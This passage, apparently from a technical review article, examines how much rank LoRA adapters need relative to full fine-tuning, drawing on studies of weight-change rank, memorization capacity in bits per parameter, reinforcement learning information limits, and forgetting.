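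This matters for the prominent claim that RL updates a small part of a model, but that the updates span almost every possible direction. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) infer this in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, where they compared released models before and after RL or preference training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, but the weight changes were "nearly full-rank". In the four models for which they report rank, it was 99.2–99.8% of the maximum.

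All the models Mukherjee and colleagues studied are in bf16, and they give no cutoff for the rank. The rank percentages they report are about what one would expect from counting directions in noise. Sparse changes can also easily have full rank. If the nonzero entries of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix are placed at random, slightly more than $\ln 4{,}096 \approx 8$ per row, or about 0.2% of all entries, are generally enough for full rank. In the changes they studied, at least 4% of entries were nonzero. Nearly full rank is therefore compatible with a few learned directions plus scattered rounding errors.

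Altaf estimated how much of the measured rank of weight changes in released models could come from rounding. The method simulates the rounding error of the base and fine-tuned models and uses the largest singular value of that error as a floor, since rounding alone cannot produce a stronger direction. The table gives the share of directions above the floor for several weight changes.

| Weight change | Size relative to weights | Entries exactly zero | Directions above 1% of the strongest | Directions above rounding floor |
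|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base to instruct | 8.4% | 2% | 98% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to instruct | 1.2% | 14% | 97% | 78% |
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT to DPO | 0.4% | 39% | 91% | 13% |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO to RL | 0.3% | 52% | 92% | 3% |

Rounding mostly doesn't affect larger changes. In the two OLMo stages, counting directions gives a rank above 90%, but only 13% and 3% of the directions are demonstrably more than rounding error. The other directions could still contain real changes too small to distinguish from that error. The simulation also overstates the error for weights that barely moved, because such a weight rounds to the same value in both models. These two stages are not among the four in Mukherjee's rank table, so they don't refute its figures, but they show that such figures need to be checked for rounding error.

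Rounding errors can account for most of the counted directions while having little effect on the model's behaviour. When Shiromani repeated the OLMo 2 DPO stage with 32-bit weights, rounding the result to bf16 changed its leverage by only 3%.

### Learned detail that looks like noise

One reply to all the spectral comparisons is that a tail can have the shape of noise and still consist of learned detail. Suppose a model stores $N$ separate facts, each as a rank-1 piece that turns its own input pattern into its own output:

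$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i b_i^{\top}.$$

If the patterns are unrelated and $N$ is much larger than the dimensions of the matrix, every entry is a sum of many independent terms. The matrix then has almost the same singular values as random noise, even though all of it is learned. Real facts share patterns, so this is an extreme case, but a large and varied training set could bring the singular values of a weight change closer to those of noise.

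Some of the experimental evidence supports the reply. The preferences that DPO taught Qwen were not visible in the leading directions, and deleting the tail removed some of the accidental gains in Abro and Tahir's models. *SMoA* (2026), which proposes a new type of adapter, cites related work by Staats and colleagues in which removing small singular values from full weight matrices made a model's text predictions worse, especially after fine-tuning. That result concerns $W_1$ rather than ΔW, so it may partly reflect damage to what the model learned in pretraining.

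The deletion tests make it unlikely that the tail contributes much to the narrow tasks tested, such as classification. They can't rule out small effects, since even the GSM8K interval includes a loss of about a point. They also can't rule out the loss of rare facts or unusual skills not covered by the benchmarks, which are what a diffuse tail most likely contains. All the tests used finished models, and none compared the tail after short and long training, so we don't know whether the directions added by longer training are more or less useful than the earlier ones.

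Comparing two runs on the same data with different random seeds would be more informative, because learned detail, unlike independent noise, should reappear in both tails. Altaf made a similar comparison, but only for the 16 strongest directions and with a different sample of data in each run.

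## How much adapter rank does a given amount of data require?

The rank of the weight change from full fine-tuning depends on the optimiser, gradient noise and rounding as well as on what the model has learned, and an adapter does not have to reproduce the whole change. The rank an adapter needs is the smallest $r$ at which some rank-$r$ change meets a chosen target, such as the training loss reached by full fine-tuning. This rank can be far below the energy rank of the full fine-tune.

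Two methods estimate the required rank without training adapters of every size. One counts the outputs the adapter has to get right, and the other counts the bits of information it has to store. For a million yes-or-no examples and a model with eight billion parameters, the first gives a rank of 1,413 and the second a rank of 1.

### Counting outputs

Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, prove that a low-rank solution always exists in a simplified model. They assume that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the outputs change in proportion to ΔW, a condition known as the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime:

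$$f_{W_0 + \Delta W}(x) \approx f_{W_0}(x) + \langle \nabla f_{W_0}(x),\, \Delta W \rangle .$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. If the model has $K$ outputs and there are $N$ training examples, the training loss depends on ΔW only through $KN$ numbers. The theorem states that if a best solution exists, then at least one best solution has a rank $r$ with

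$$\frac{r(r+1)}{2} \le KN .$$

The proof starts from any best solution and lowers its rank. As in an adapter, the weight change is $\Delta W = BA$, with rank $r$. Stacking $B$ on top of $A^{\top}$ gives a tall matrix $Q$ with $r$ columns, and $Z = QQ^{\top}$ is a symmetric matrix of rank $r$ with $\Delta W$ in its upper right corner. The symmetric matrices confined to the same $r$ directions as $Z$ form a space of $r(r+1)/2$ dimensions, the number of independent entries in a symmetric $r \times r$ matrix. Keeping all the outputs fixed imposes $KN$ linear conditions on this space. If the space has more than $KN$ dimensions, it contains a nonzero matrix that satisfies every condition, and adding a multiple of that matrix to $Z$ leaves the loss unchanged. The right multiple cancels one of the $r$ directions, which gives an equally good solution of lower rank. This step can be repeated until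 $r(r+1)/2$ is no larger than $KN$.

For a task with one output per example, such as a yes-or-no question, the bound is 44 for 1,000 examples and 1,413 for 1,000,000, so a thousand times as much data raises the bound by a factor of only 32.

Both values are upper limits on the required rank, and probably very loose ones. The theorem has to hold for every possible data set, and the bound ignores how many weight matrices the model has. Applying the same argument to each of the 224 layer matrices of Llama-3.1-8B separately gives

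$$\sum_i \frac{r_i(r_i+1)}{2} \le KN ,$$

so for a million examples the average rank need not exceed 94. Even that may be far too high. A rank-1 adapter on all of these matrices has over 2.6 million adjustable numbers with which to fit a million outputs. Jang and colleagues leave open how low the rank can go before no good solution exists.

Their second theorem concerns whether training can find the solution. If $r(r+1)/2$ is greater than $KN$, then after a tiny random change to the loss there are no bad local minima where gradient descent could get stuck. Training could still be slow. In tests on a linearised RoBERTa-base with 32 examples and two labels, where the theorem applies from rank 11, training reached the same loss at different ranks but took longer at lower ones.

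The choice of $K$ makes the bound nearly useless for text generation. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and computes a score for each of them at every position, so every predicted token adds 128,000 outputs. After about 65 tokens, the bound exceeds 4,096, the highest rank possible in most of the model's matrices. Counting only the correct token's score would give a bound of 999 for 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each, but the loss also depends on the other scores.

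The linear approximation is another obstacle. Jang and colleagues base it on experiments by Malladi and co-authors, who used small data sets and found that it held for many language tasks, though not all, when they phrased the task as a text to complete. Long training on a million examples moves the weights farther from their starting values, which makes the approximation less accurate.

### Bits per parameter

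The other estimate treats the adapter as a storage device. A model that assigns probability $p(x)$ to a text $x$ can compress it to $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits. If the text consists of $T$ tokens drawn at random from $V$ possibilities, there is no pattern to learn, and a model that has not memorised it needs at least $T \log_2 V$ bits on average. Any saving must come from storage:

$$m(x) = \max\big(0,\; T\log_2 V + \log_2 p(x)\big).$$

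Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models from scratch on increasingly large sets of random sequences and measured how many fewer bits each set took to encode with the trained model than without it. The total saving levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

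In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) applied the method to adapters. Their sequences had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each contained 704 bits. Most measurements used a model with 2.2 million parameters, which made it practical to train for 256,000 steps.

| Trained weights | Number of parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
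| Rank 16, attention and MLP | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Rank 5, MLP only | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| Rank 3, attention and MLP | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| Rank 1, attention and MLP | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| Rank 8, attention only | 37,000 | 2.03 |

The MLP adapter stored 51% more information per parameter than the attention adapter of almost the same size. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the MLP adapter stored more than four times as much, 2.27 bits per parameter compared with 0.53, although attention adapters on that model were sensitive to the learning rate. Tan and colleagues point out that an MLP adapter changes the model's internal state at a position directly, while an attention adapter acts through averages over earlier positions.

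Storage also grew slightly faster than the number of parameters. Going from rank 1 to rank 16 multiplied the parameters by 16 and the stored bits by 23, so storage grew roughly as $r^{1.13}$. This cannot continue for long, because at that rate an adapter of about rank 50 would store more bits per parameter than full fine-tuning does.

Tan and colleagues measured capacity only at rank 1 when they put adapters on all linear layers of larger pretrained models. After 16,000 steps, Qwen2.5-0.5B stored 2.22 bits per parameter and Qwen2.5-1.5B stored 2.00. Both values were still rising, and the smaller model reached 2.53 after 64,000 steps.

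Pretraining the frozen model did not increase how much random data an adapter could store. A rank-16 adapter at first stored 2.80 bits per parameter on the pretrained small model and 0.71 on a randomly initialised copy, but the random model's output scores were too small to make any token likely. When Tan and colleagues let training adjust a single number that multiplied all the scores, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random model and 2.96 on the pretrained one. This result is some reason to expect similar capacities on other base models.

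### Capacity and training time

Reaching these capacities takes far more repetition than ordinary fine-tuning provides. The rank-16 adapter in the table was trained for roughly 32,000 passes over its 4,096 sequences, and the Qwen2.5-0.5B adapter for about 320 passes in its first 16,000 steps. With shorter training, an adapter can fail to learn new material even when it has plenty of capacity left.

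This probably explains why *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of tokens learned per parameter peaked at about rank 4 and then declined, whereas Tan and colleagues found that storage per parameter rose with rank. Back, Lee and colleagues trained adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to recall invented phone numbers or false statements, such as that Paris is in Italy, from sets of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Recall dropped sharply once a set exceeded a certain size, and that size was larger for higher ranks.

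The low-rank adapters in this experiment were far below capacity. With a vocabulary of 128,000, even random text contains only 17 bits per token, or 340,000 bits in 20,000 tokens. A rank-2 adapter on all layers of Llama-3.1-8B should be able to hold about 11 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. Every run had 1,500 steps of eight examples regardless of set size, so a set twenty times as large got a twentieth of the repetitions. The test design also causes part of the decline at high ranks. No set had more than 20,000 tokens, so among adapters that could learn everything, those with more parameters automatically scored lower.

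Back and colleagues also split a 64,000-token phone book among eight rank-4 adapters. Together, these recalled more than a single rank-32 adapter with the same total number of parameters, as long as each question went to the right adapter. Repetition may explain this result too, because if training ran for the same number of steps for every adapter, the small ones would have trained on each entry eight times as often as the large one.

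The rank required also depends on the training objective. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, trained adapters in one MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B to recall phone numbers. With ordinary SFT, exact recall averaged 0.5% at rank 1 and 59% at rank 64. Recall at rank 64 rose to 100% when training concentrated on tokens the model did not yet predict reliably. The adapter had the same number of parameters in both cases, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the 41% that ordinary SFT failed to recall.

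Across their experiments, the reduction in average loss $\Delta\mathcal{L}$ followed a power law in rank $r$ and text length $\ell$:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} = C\, r^{\alpha}\, \ell^{-\beta} + b ,$$

where the constants depend on the model and the data. However, a low average loss did not guarantee exact recall. A single wrong token can derail everything after it, and in one set of runs the same position was responsible for 28% of all failures. A count of stored bits therefore doesn't show how many complete facts a model can reproduce.

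### How many bits there are to store

For supervised training, the first pass over the data gives an upper bound on the information in it. Suppose the model predicts each token before training on it. The sum of the losses, in bits, is

$$H_{\text{data}} \le \sum_t -\log_2 p_{t}(x_t),$$

where $p_t$ is the prediction of the model as it stands when it reaches token $x_t$. Someone with the same pretrained model and the same training program could reconstruct the whole data set from a message of this length, by decoding a token, training on it and decoding the next. Thinking Machines puts the usual loss at around 1 bit per token, so memorising 100 million tokens takes at most about 100 million bits.

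Reinforcement learning supplies much less. In a policy-gradient method such as GRPO, the update from one of the model's answers, $\tau$, is

$$G = \mathrm{Adv} \cdot \nabla \log p(\tau),$$

where the advantage, Adv, is the answer's reward minus an average reward. The model wrote the answer itself, so the gradient term contains no new information about the rule $R$ that assigns rewards. New information about $R$ can only come through the advantage, which gives

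$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\mathrm{Adv}).$$

The left side is the information in the update about the reward rule, given the training so far, and the right side is the entropy of the advantage. If the reward only marks an answer as right or wrong, the right side is roughly 1 bit per answer (one episode), however many tokens the answer has. By contrast, a supervised answer of a thousand tokens could supply about a thousand bits.

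In one experiment, Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each. At one bit per answer, this supplied at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, more than enough to hold them. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million episodes, which at the same rate supplied at most 5.3 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, these would also fit in a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B, and a rank-1 adapter on DeepSeek's much larger model would have more parameters.

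The limit of 1 bit applies to policy-gradient methods, not to reinforcement learning in general. A method that also trains the model to predict its surroundings could learn more from each episode. A policy-gradient method can also learn less than 1 bit, and it learns nothing if the model never earns a reward.

Tan and colleagues tested the argument by planting secret codes in the training data of a rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. SFT stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% of the information in eight-digit codes. GRPO stored none, because the model rarely guessed a code and so rarely earned a reward. On three-digit addition, which the model could mostly do already, GRPO stored a total of about 57 bits across 2,000 training examples, compared with 193 for SFT at the same accuracy. The one-bit limit restricts what GRPO can learn about answers the model doesn't produce,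 but the weights can still store an answer that is frequently rewarded.

### Converting tokens to rank

Dividing the bits to be stored by the bits that each unit of rank can hold gives the rank needed to memorise a data set:

$$r \approx \frac{D\,h}{c\,P} .$$

Here $D$ is the number of tokens, $h$ the bits per token, $c$ the bits stored per parameter and $P$ the number of parameters that each unit of rank adds. By Thinking Machines' count, a rank-256 adapter on all layers of Llama-3.1-8B has 0.70 billion parameters, so $P$ is about 2.73 million. For 100 million tokens at 1 bit each, the range measured by Tan and colleagues gives

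$$r \approx \frac{100}{3.4 \times 2.73} \approx 11 \quad \text{to} \quad r \approx \frac{100}{2.0 \times 2.73} \approx 18 .$$

Ten times as many tokens would need about ten times the rank, or slightly less if storage per parameter keeps rising with rank. The required rank also depends heavily on where the adapter is placed. An attention-only adapter has about 0.98 million parameters per unit of rank, so the same data would need a rank of about 50 if each parameter stores 2.03 bits, as measured on the small model, and about 190 if each stores 0.53 bits, as measured on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

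These ranks are what an adapter needs to memorise every token. A model that only has to do well on new examples can ignore accidental details, such as the exact wording of an answer, and can replace thousands of separate facts with one general rule. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text instead of random sequences, the models memorised individual examples until they reached capacity. With larger data sets, they stored less about individual examples and more about general patterns. In the addition experiment, SFT stored 193 bits about its training examples, less than 0.01% of the adapter's capacity at 2 bits per parameter. Thinking Machines also says that the first-pass loss overestimates the capacity needed for generalisation, and treats the requirement for supervised learning as an open question.

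*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) provides the most extreme evidence. Its adapter changes each weight matrix only along two of the matrix's strongest existing directions, and a few numbers shared by all layers control how it combines them. With 13 trainable numbers, GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 76% to 91%, while SFT with the same adapter reached 83%. The rewards from the GRPO run's roughly 90,000 episodes could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, but thirteen 16-bit numbers can hold only 208 bits.

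Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and mainly learned a different style, such as writing longer solutions. They tested only mathematics, and note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable parameters to reach the same performance.

An adapter with enough capacity to memorise its training data may still not generalise. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 500 examples of the rule $3x + 5y + 7$. With ordinary SFT, a rank-2 adapter got all the tested training examples right but only 38% of new ones, and a rank-16 adapter got only 41% of new ones right. The conversion rule also doesn't predict how fast an adapter learns, so a rank above the estimate may still be worthwhile if it shortens training.

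The range of 11 to 18 is an extrapolation. Nobody has measured adapter storage capacity this way on an eight-billion-parameter model. The 2.0-bit value comes from a rank-1 adapter on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. That adapter's storage was still increasing, so the rank of 18 may be too high. The 3.4-bit value comes from a model about 3,600 times smaller than Llama-3.1-8B, trained for tens of thousands of passes over random tokens.

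## What happens when low-rank adapters are trained on growing amounts of data?

If large data sets need high-rank weight changes, low-rank adapters should match full fine-tuning at first and fall behind as the data grow, starting with the lowest ranks. This is roughly what happens in continued pretraining and long supervised runs, although part of the gap is probably due to training settings that don't suit adapters. In reinforcement learning, even very low-rank adapters mostly match full fine-tuning.

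### Code and mathematics on Llama-2-7B

Biderman and colleagues trained adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 on all seven weight matrices in each layer of Llama-2-7B and compared them with full fine-tuning. The table gives the share of HumanEval programming problems solved at the first attempt after continued pretraining on Python code.

| Tokens (billions) | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
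|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.143 | 0.142 | 0.144 | 0.152 |
| 1 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.143 | 0.172 |
| 4 | 0.154 | 0.157 | 0.159 | 0.218 |
| 8 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.208 | 0.258 |
| 20 | 0.162 | 0.196 | 0.224 | 0.263 |

The best adapter needed 20 billion tokens to reach about the same score as full fine-tuning at 4 billion. The three ranks are indistinguishable up to a billion tokens, then separate in the expected order. Biderman and colleagues describe the gap with full fine-tuning as growing with more data, but at rank 256 it is widest at 4 billion tokens (5.9 points) and narrows to 3.9 points by the end. At rank 16 it reaches about 10 points at 8 billion tokens and stays there. On code, the high-rank adapter therefore seems to learn more slowly than full fine-tuning, while the low-rank one seems stuck. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a score near 25% has a standard error of up to 3 points,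 though comparing models on the same problems is more precise.

When the training data was mathematical web pages, the gap between full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters kept widening. Between 4 and 20 billion tokens, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 22.4% to 29.3% with full fine-tuning, but only from 19.3% to 20.2% with the rank-256 adapter. The rank-16 adapter never got above 16.5%, compared with 14.5% for the model before training.

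Instruction tuning used far less data, and a high-rank adapter closed the gap with full fine-tuning. On the code instructions, the rank-256 adapter solved 49.8% of HumanEval after four passes over the data, while full fine-tuning reached its best score, 49.7%, after eight. The rank-64 and rank-16 adapters solved 41.7% and 35.8% after four passes. On the mathematics instructions, the rank-64 adapter scored 62.4% on GSM8K, close to full fine-tuning's best of 64.2%. Biderman and colleagues suggest that mathematics problems written in English are closer than code to the model's pretraining data.

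Limited storage capacity doesn't easily explain why rank 16 did poorly on the code instructions. By the bit count in the previous section, a rank-16 adapter could hold about 80 to 140 million bits, and the data set contains at most about 73 million. Four passes over the data may have been too few, since the experiments behind that bit count used hundreds or thousands.

The same researchers also trained on the Tülu-v2 mixture, about 326,000 examples of conversation, mathematics, code and other tasks. On MT-bench, where GPT-4 grades the model's replies in 80 conversations, adapters of every rank came within one standard error of full fine-tuning. On GSM8K, a mathematics test, the best scores were 28.0% at rank 16, 29.5% at rank 64, 33.5% at rank 256 and 32.4% for full fine-tuning. In the same training run, rank 16 was therefore enough for conversation but probably not for mathematics, so the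 rank an adapter needs depends on more than the amount of data.

### Loss curves at ranks 1 to 512

Thinking Machines varied the rank much more widely, from 1 to 512, on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. It tuned the learning rate separately for each condition and compared losses instead of benchmark scores. The supervised runs made one pass over Tülu 3, a general instruction set, and over part of OpenThoughts 3, a set of long reasoning answers. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* puts Tülu 3 at about a million prompts and 500 million tokens, and the full OpenThoughts 3 at 1.2 million prompts and 10 billion tokens.

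With full fine-tuning and high-rank adapters, the loss fell along nearly the same line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps. Low-rank and medium-rank adapters followed this line at first, but after a number of steps that rose with the rank, their loss continued to fall more slowly. This is the most direct evidence that longer training on more data uses more adapter rank. Each run made a single pass through its data, so the number of steps and the number of distinct examples grew together, as in most of the full fine-tuning experiments.

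Other differences in performance had little to do with rank. On a subset of 10,000 reasoning examples, increasing the batch size hurt adapters more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank did not help. With batches of 32 examples, the gap was small and shrank during training. Thinking Machines suspects that the product $BA$ is harder to optimise than a single full matrix. Performance also depended on which layers had adapters. An attention-only adapter of rank 256 did worse than an MLP-only adapter of rank 128, although both had about a quarter of a billion parameters. Adding attention adapters to the MLP adapters did not improve performance further.

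Comparing methods at equal numbers of steps also puts adapters at a slight disadvantage, because each of their steps is cheaper. For an $N$ by $N$ matrix, one training token costs

$$\text{full fine-tuning: } 3N^2, \qquad \text{adapter of rank } r\text{: } 2N^2 + 6Nr$$

multiplications. The adapter saves most of the third $N^2$, which full fine-tuning spends on computing a gradient for every weight. With $N = 4{,}096$ and $r = 256$, the adapter needs 79% as much computation, so it can take about a quarter more steps for the same cost. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) gives a practical example, in which Qwen3-0.6B learned a reasoning task in stages of increasing length. A rank-8 adapter needed 1.56 times as many steps as full fine-tuning to complete the last stage but 0.95 times the computation. For rank 64 the figures were 1.13 and 0.85.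 Each condition used one random seed. The savings may not show up as time, since Biderman and colleagues found that standard software tended to train adapters more slowly than full models at a fixed batch size.

### Why the two studies differ

The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Both found that a high-rank adapter can match full fine-tuning on instruction data, and Thinking Machines accepts that adapters do worse than full fine-tuning on data sets large enough to resemble pretraining. The most obvious difference between the studies is the volume of data. Twenty billion tokens of code contain roughly ten times as many bits as a rank-256 adapter on Llama-2-7B could store, while a single pass over Tülu 3 is within its capacity.

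The gap in continued pretraining was probably larger than it had to be because the adapters' learning rate was too low. Biderman and colleagues found in their instruction-tuning experiments that adapters work best at about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, and Thinking Machines found the same ratio across 14 models. Yet the listed settings for continued pretraining on code use the same rate, $10^{-5}$, for both methods. The adapters trained on mathematical web pages had four times the rate of full fine-tuning, still below the recommended ratio, and they fell even further behind. A better rate might therefore narrow the gap without closing it. Neither study reran the code experiment with a rate ten times as high.

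The large batches of the code runs could also have contributed, but they can't have been a severe handicap everywhere, because the rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning on the code instructions with the same number of sequences per batch. Both studies put adapters on the attention and MLP matrices in their main comparisons, so the choice of layers doesn't explain the disagreement.

Loss and benchmark scores can also lead to different conclusions about similar models. As in the recall experiments, one wrong token can make an answer wrong even when the average loss is low, so two adapters with almost the same loss could differ by several points on HumanEval. HumanEval also has only 164 problems, so its scores may not show a small but steady difference that is clear in the loss.

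The studies still conflict over the scaling constant α. Biderman and colleagues set $\alpha = 2r$, giving a multiplier $\alpha/r$ of 2 at every rank. At rank 256, this did much better than $\alpha = 32$ at every learning rate they tried. Thinking Machines used $\alpha = 32$ throughout, which gives a multiplier of only 1/8 at rank 256, and could not find anything better.

*The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) supports the larger values. It follows the Thinking Machines set-up, with Llama 3 models of one and eight billion parameters, and its main example is a set of 100,000 Tülu 3 conversations. The loss on unseen conversations kept improving as α rose, even with the best learning rate for each α. At learning rates normal for full fine-tuning, the best α was at least 256 and grew roughly as the square root of the rank. The proposed explanation starts from what one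 step does to the product of the two adapter matrices:

$$(B + \Delta B)(A + \Delta A) - BA = B\,\Delta A + \Delta B\, A + \Delta B\,\Delta A .$$

The first two terms on the right follow the gradient, while the last is a by-product of changing both matrices at once and may point in any direction. Because Adam's steps are about as large as the learning rate η, the first two terms grow as $\alpha\eta$ after scaling and the last as $\alpha\eta^2$. A higher α therefore speeds up learning without increasing the relative size of the by-product, whereas a higher learning rate increases it. If this is right, many published comparisons have underestimated adapters, though how much depends on the learning rates they used.

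### Reinforcement learning and long reasoning

In Thinking Machines' reinforcement learning runs, Llama-3.1-8B reached the same best accuracy on GSM8K and MATH with a rank-1 adapter as with full fine-tuning. On DeepMath, a larger and harder dataset, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B gave almost identical learning curves at their best learning rates, and the models' answers grew longer in the same way. These results fit the estimate that a reward supplies only about one bit of information per answer.

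Other experiments give less uniform results. *ETR* (2026), which rewards efficient reasoning, reports an average accuracy of 65.0% at rank 16, 68.0% at rank 32, 67.8% at rank 64 and 68.0% with full fine-tuning. More than half of the shortfall at rank 16 comes from one of the four benchmarks (46.7% against 53.3%), so the gap is weak evidence that rank 16 is too low. *BoostLoRA* (Anantha, Levato and Price, 2026) cites a study by Yin and co-authors in which rank-1 adapters failed to learn reasoning by reinforcement learning. That contradicts the result from Thinking Machines, possibly because of differences in the learning rate or α, which both strongly affect small adapters.

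Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on long reasoning answers would probably strain adapters most, because each answer can contain thousands of tokens. *SRPO* (2026) cites Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* for a 13% lag behind full fine-tuning after large-scale SFT. With *SRPO*'s own method, in which the model learns from its own answers and gets feedback on every token, a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of the score of full fine-tuning on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The difference is about 1.6 percentage points, or half a problem on a 30-problem exam. *SRPO* attributes the smaller lag to richer feedback, but SFT also gives feedback on every token, so it may matter more that the model writes the answers itself.

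In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), a reasoning model with a rank-8 adapter scored far lower than before on two programming benchmarks after nine passes over its training data. It also scored significantly lower than the fully fine-tuned model. The paper suggests that the adapter had too little capacity to adjust to data unlike the model's own answers. But it reports results for only one rank, so the learning rate or the number of passes could equally explain the failure. None of these comparisons on reasoning shows how the required rank changes as the supervised data grow.

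### Adapters that leave part of their rank unused

Raising an adapter's rank gives it more directions to use, but training may leave them unused. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping trained adapters for RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large on three language-understanding tasks, with ranks from 1 up to the full dimension of the layer. The stable rank of the weight change rose much more slowly than the permitted rank and stayed in a narrow range. They conclude that adapters work well because training keeps their effective rank low, and that this is a useful restraint.

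A single strong direction can keep the stable rank low, so a second measure is useful. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports the entropy effective rank for RoBERTa on MultiNLI. With a fixed α of 8, an adapter of rank 768 had an effective rank below 50. With $\alpha = 2r$, the effective rank at the same adapter rank was apparently always above 100, and full fine-tuning gave values above 400. The number of directions in use therefore depends on the scale as well as on the adapter's permitted rank.

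The adapter's formula helps to explain this. Writing $b_i$ for the columns of $B$ and $a_i$ for the rows of $A$ gives

$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r} \sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i a_i^{\top},$$

which is α times the average of $r$ rank-1 pieces. All the pieces start from the same random distribution, so the expected first update is the same for each, and their average doesn't depend on $r$. Thinking Machines did in fact see nearly identical learning curves for all ranks early in training. Extra rank makes a difference only later, when the pieces have come to do different things. If α stays fixed as the rank rises, each piece also counts for less, and a high-rank adapter can end up with a solution that a much smaller one could have represented.

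### Raising the rank by merging

Another way to get a high rank is to train several small adapters in succession, merging each into the weights before starting the next. After $T$ adapters of rank $r$, the total change can have a rank of up to $rT$, but the rank will be lower if the adapters keep changing the weights in the same directions.

Anantha and colleagues prevent this overlap by assigning directions in advance. Their method extends the tiny adapter of *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. In each round, they collect the training problems the model still gets wrong, train a new rank-2 adapter with 12 adjustable numbers on them, and merge it into the model. The first round uses the two strongest directions of the pretrained matrix, the second round the next two, and so on. Because these directions are perpendicular, the ranks add up exactly, and 20 rounds give a change of rank 40.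 The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after reinforcement learning.

| Training | Rank of total change | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small adapter | 2 | 80.9% | 64.0% |
| One adapter with 12 numbers | 40 | 85.2% | 64.8% |
| 20 adapters, same directions | about 2 | 87.7% | 67.3% |
| 20 adapters, new directions each time | 40 | 89.1% | 68.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | no limit | 87.0% | 69.0% |

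Most of the improvement on GSM8K comes from the repeated rounds rather than the higher rank. Twenty rounds in the same two directions gained 6.8 points over a single adapter, and moving to new directions added another 1.4. With 1,319 test problems, the standard error of a difference between two independent scores is about 1.2 points, so the effect of the added rank is uncertain. The comparison with full fine-tuning is also inexact, because those results come from the earlier paper, which did not concentrate training on the model's mistakes.

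Merging alone seems to achieve little. When Anantha and colleagues tested an older method that merges ordinary adapters without assigning them separate directions, accuracy generally peaked within three merges. Their own method is slow, taking 184 hours on eight GPUs for GSM8K.

### What adapters forget

Adapters also often do less damage to the model's existing abilities. Biderman and colleagues measured this by averaging the model's scores on three tests of common sense and school science unrelated to the training data. A lower average means the model has forgotten more.

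| Training data | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 20 billion tokens | 0.635 | 0.626 | 0.617 | 0.545 |
| Mathematical web pages, 20 billion tokens | 0.637 | 0.627 | 0.616 | 0.618 |
| Code instructions, 4 passes | 0.652 | 0.632 | 0.631 | 0.512 |
| Code instructions, 8 passes | 0.646 | 0.580 | 0.552 | 0.446 |
| Mathematics instructions, 16 passes | 0.596 | 0.568 | 0.567 | 0.559 |

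Among the adapters, a higher rank went with more forgetting in every row. Full fine-tuning on code had the highest rank and forgot the most. But rank alone does not explain these differences. In the second row, full fine-tuning on mathematical web pages was just as free to use every direction and learned far more than the adapters, yet it forgot no more than the rank-256 adapter. The web pages are largely ordinary English, which may have kept the model closer to its original abilities.

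Adapters forgot less than full fine-tuning even when they learned the new task about as well. On the code instructions, the rank-256 adapter after four passes and full fine-tuning after eight had nearly the same HumanEval score, but the adapter scored 0.631 on the unrelated tests and full fine-tuning scored 0.446. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* likewise found that adapters for RoBERTa forgot less at equal accuracy on the new task.

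### Is rank the cause of forgetting?

Lower rank can instead lead to more forgetting. In another experiment in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, RoBERTa learned six tasks one after the other, with each adapter merged into the weights before the next task. RoBERTa forgot earlier tasks faster with adapters than with full fine-tuning, and it forgot the most at the lowest ranks.

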